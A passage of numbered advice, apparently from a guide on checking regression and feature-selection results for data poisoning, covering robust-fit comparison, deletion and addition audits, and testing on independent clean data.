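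4. **Compare the result with a robust fit, but don't simply replace one with the other.** A disagreement is a reason to inspect the records. An agreement is weak evidence, because TRIM made the false coefficient larger. With LASSO, compare the ranking with that of ridge regression, which was more stable in the malware experiment.
5. **Run a deletion audit and an addition audit.** If possible, get a proven minimum and compare it with what each source supplied. For example, if reversing a sign takes at least 178 deletions and no source supplied more than 100 records, no single source can have created that sign by adding false ones.
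6. **Test the finding on data that the original contributors couldn't influence.** In the earlier example, a random split of the poisoned file made the irrelevant feature look useful, and only clean data from elsewhere exposed it.
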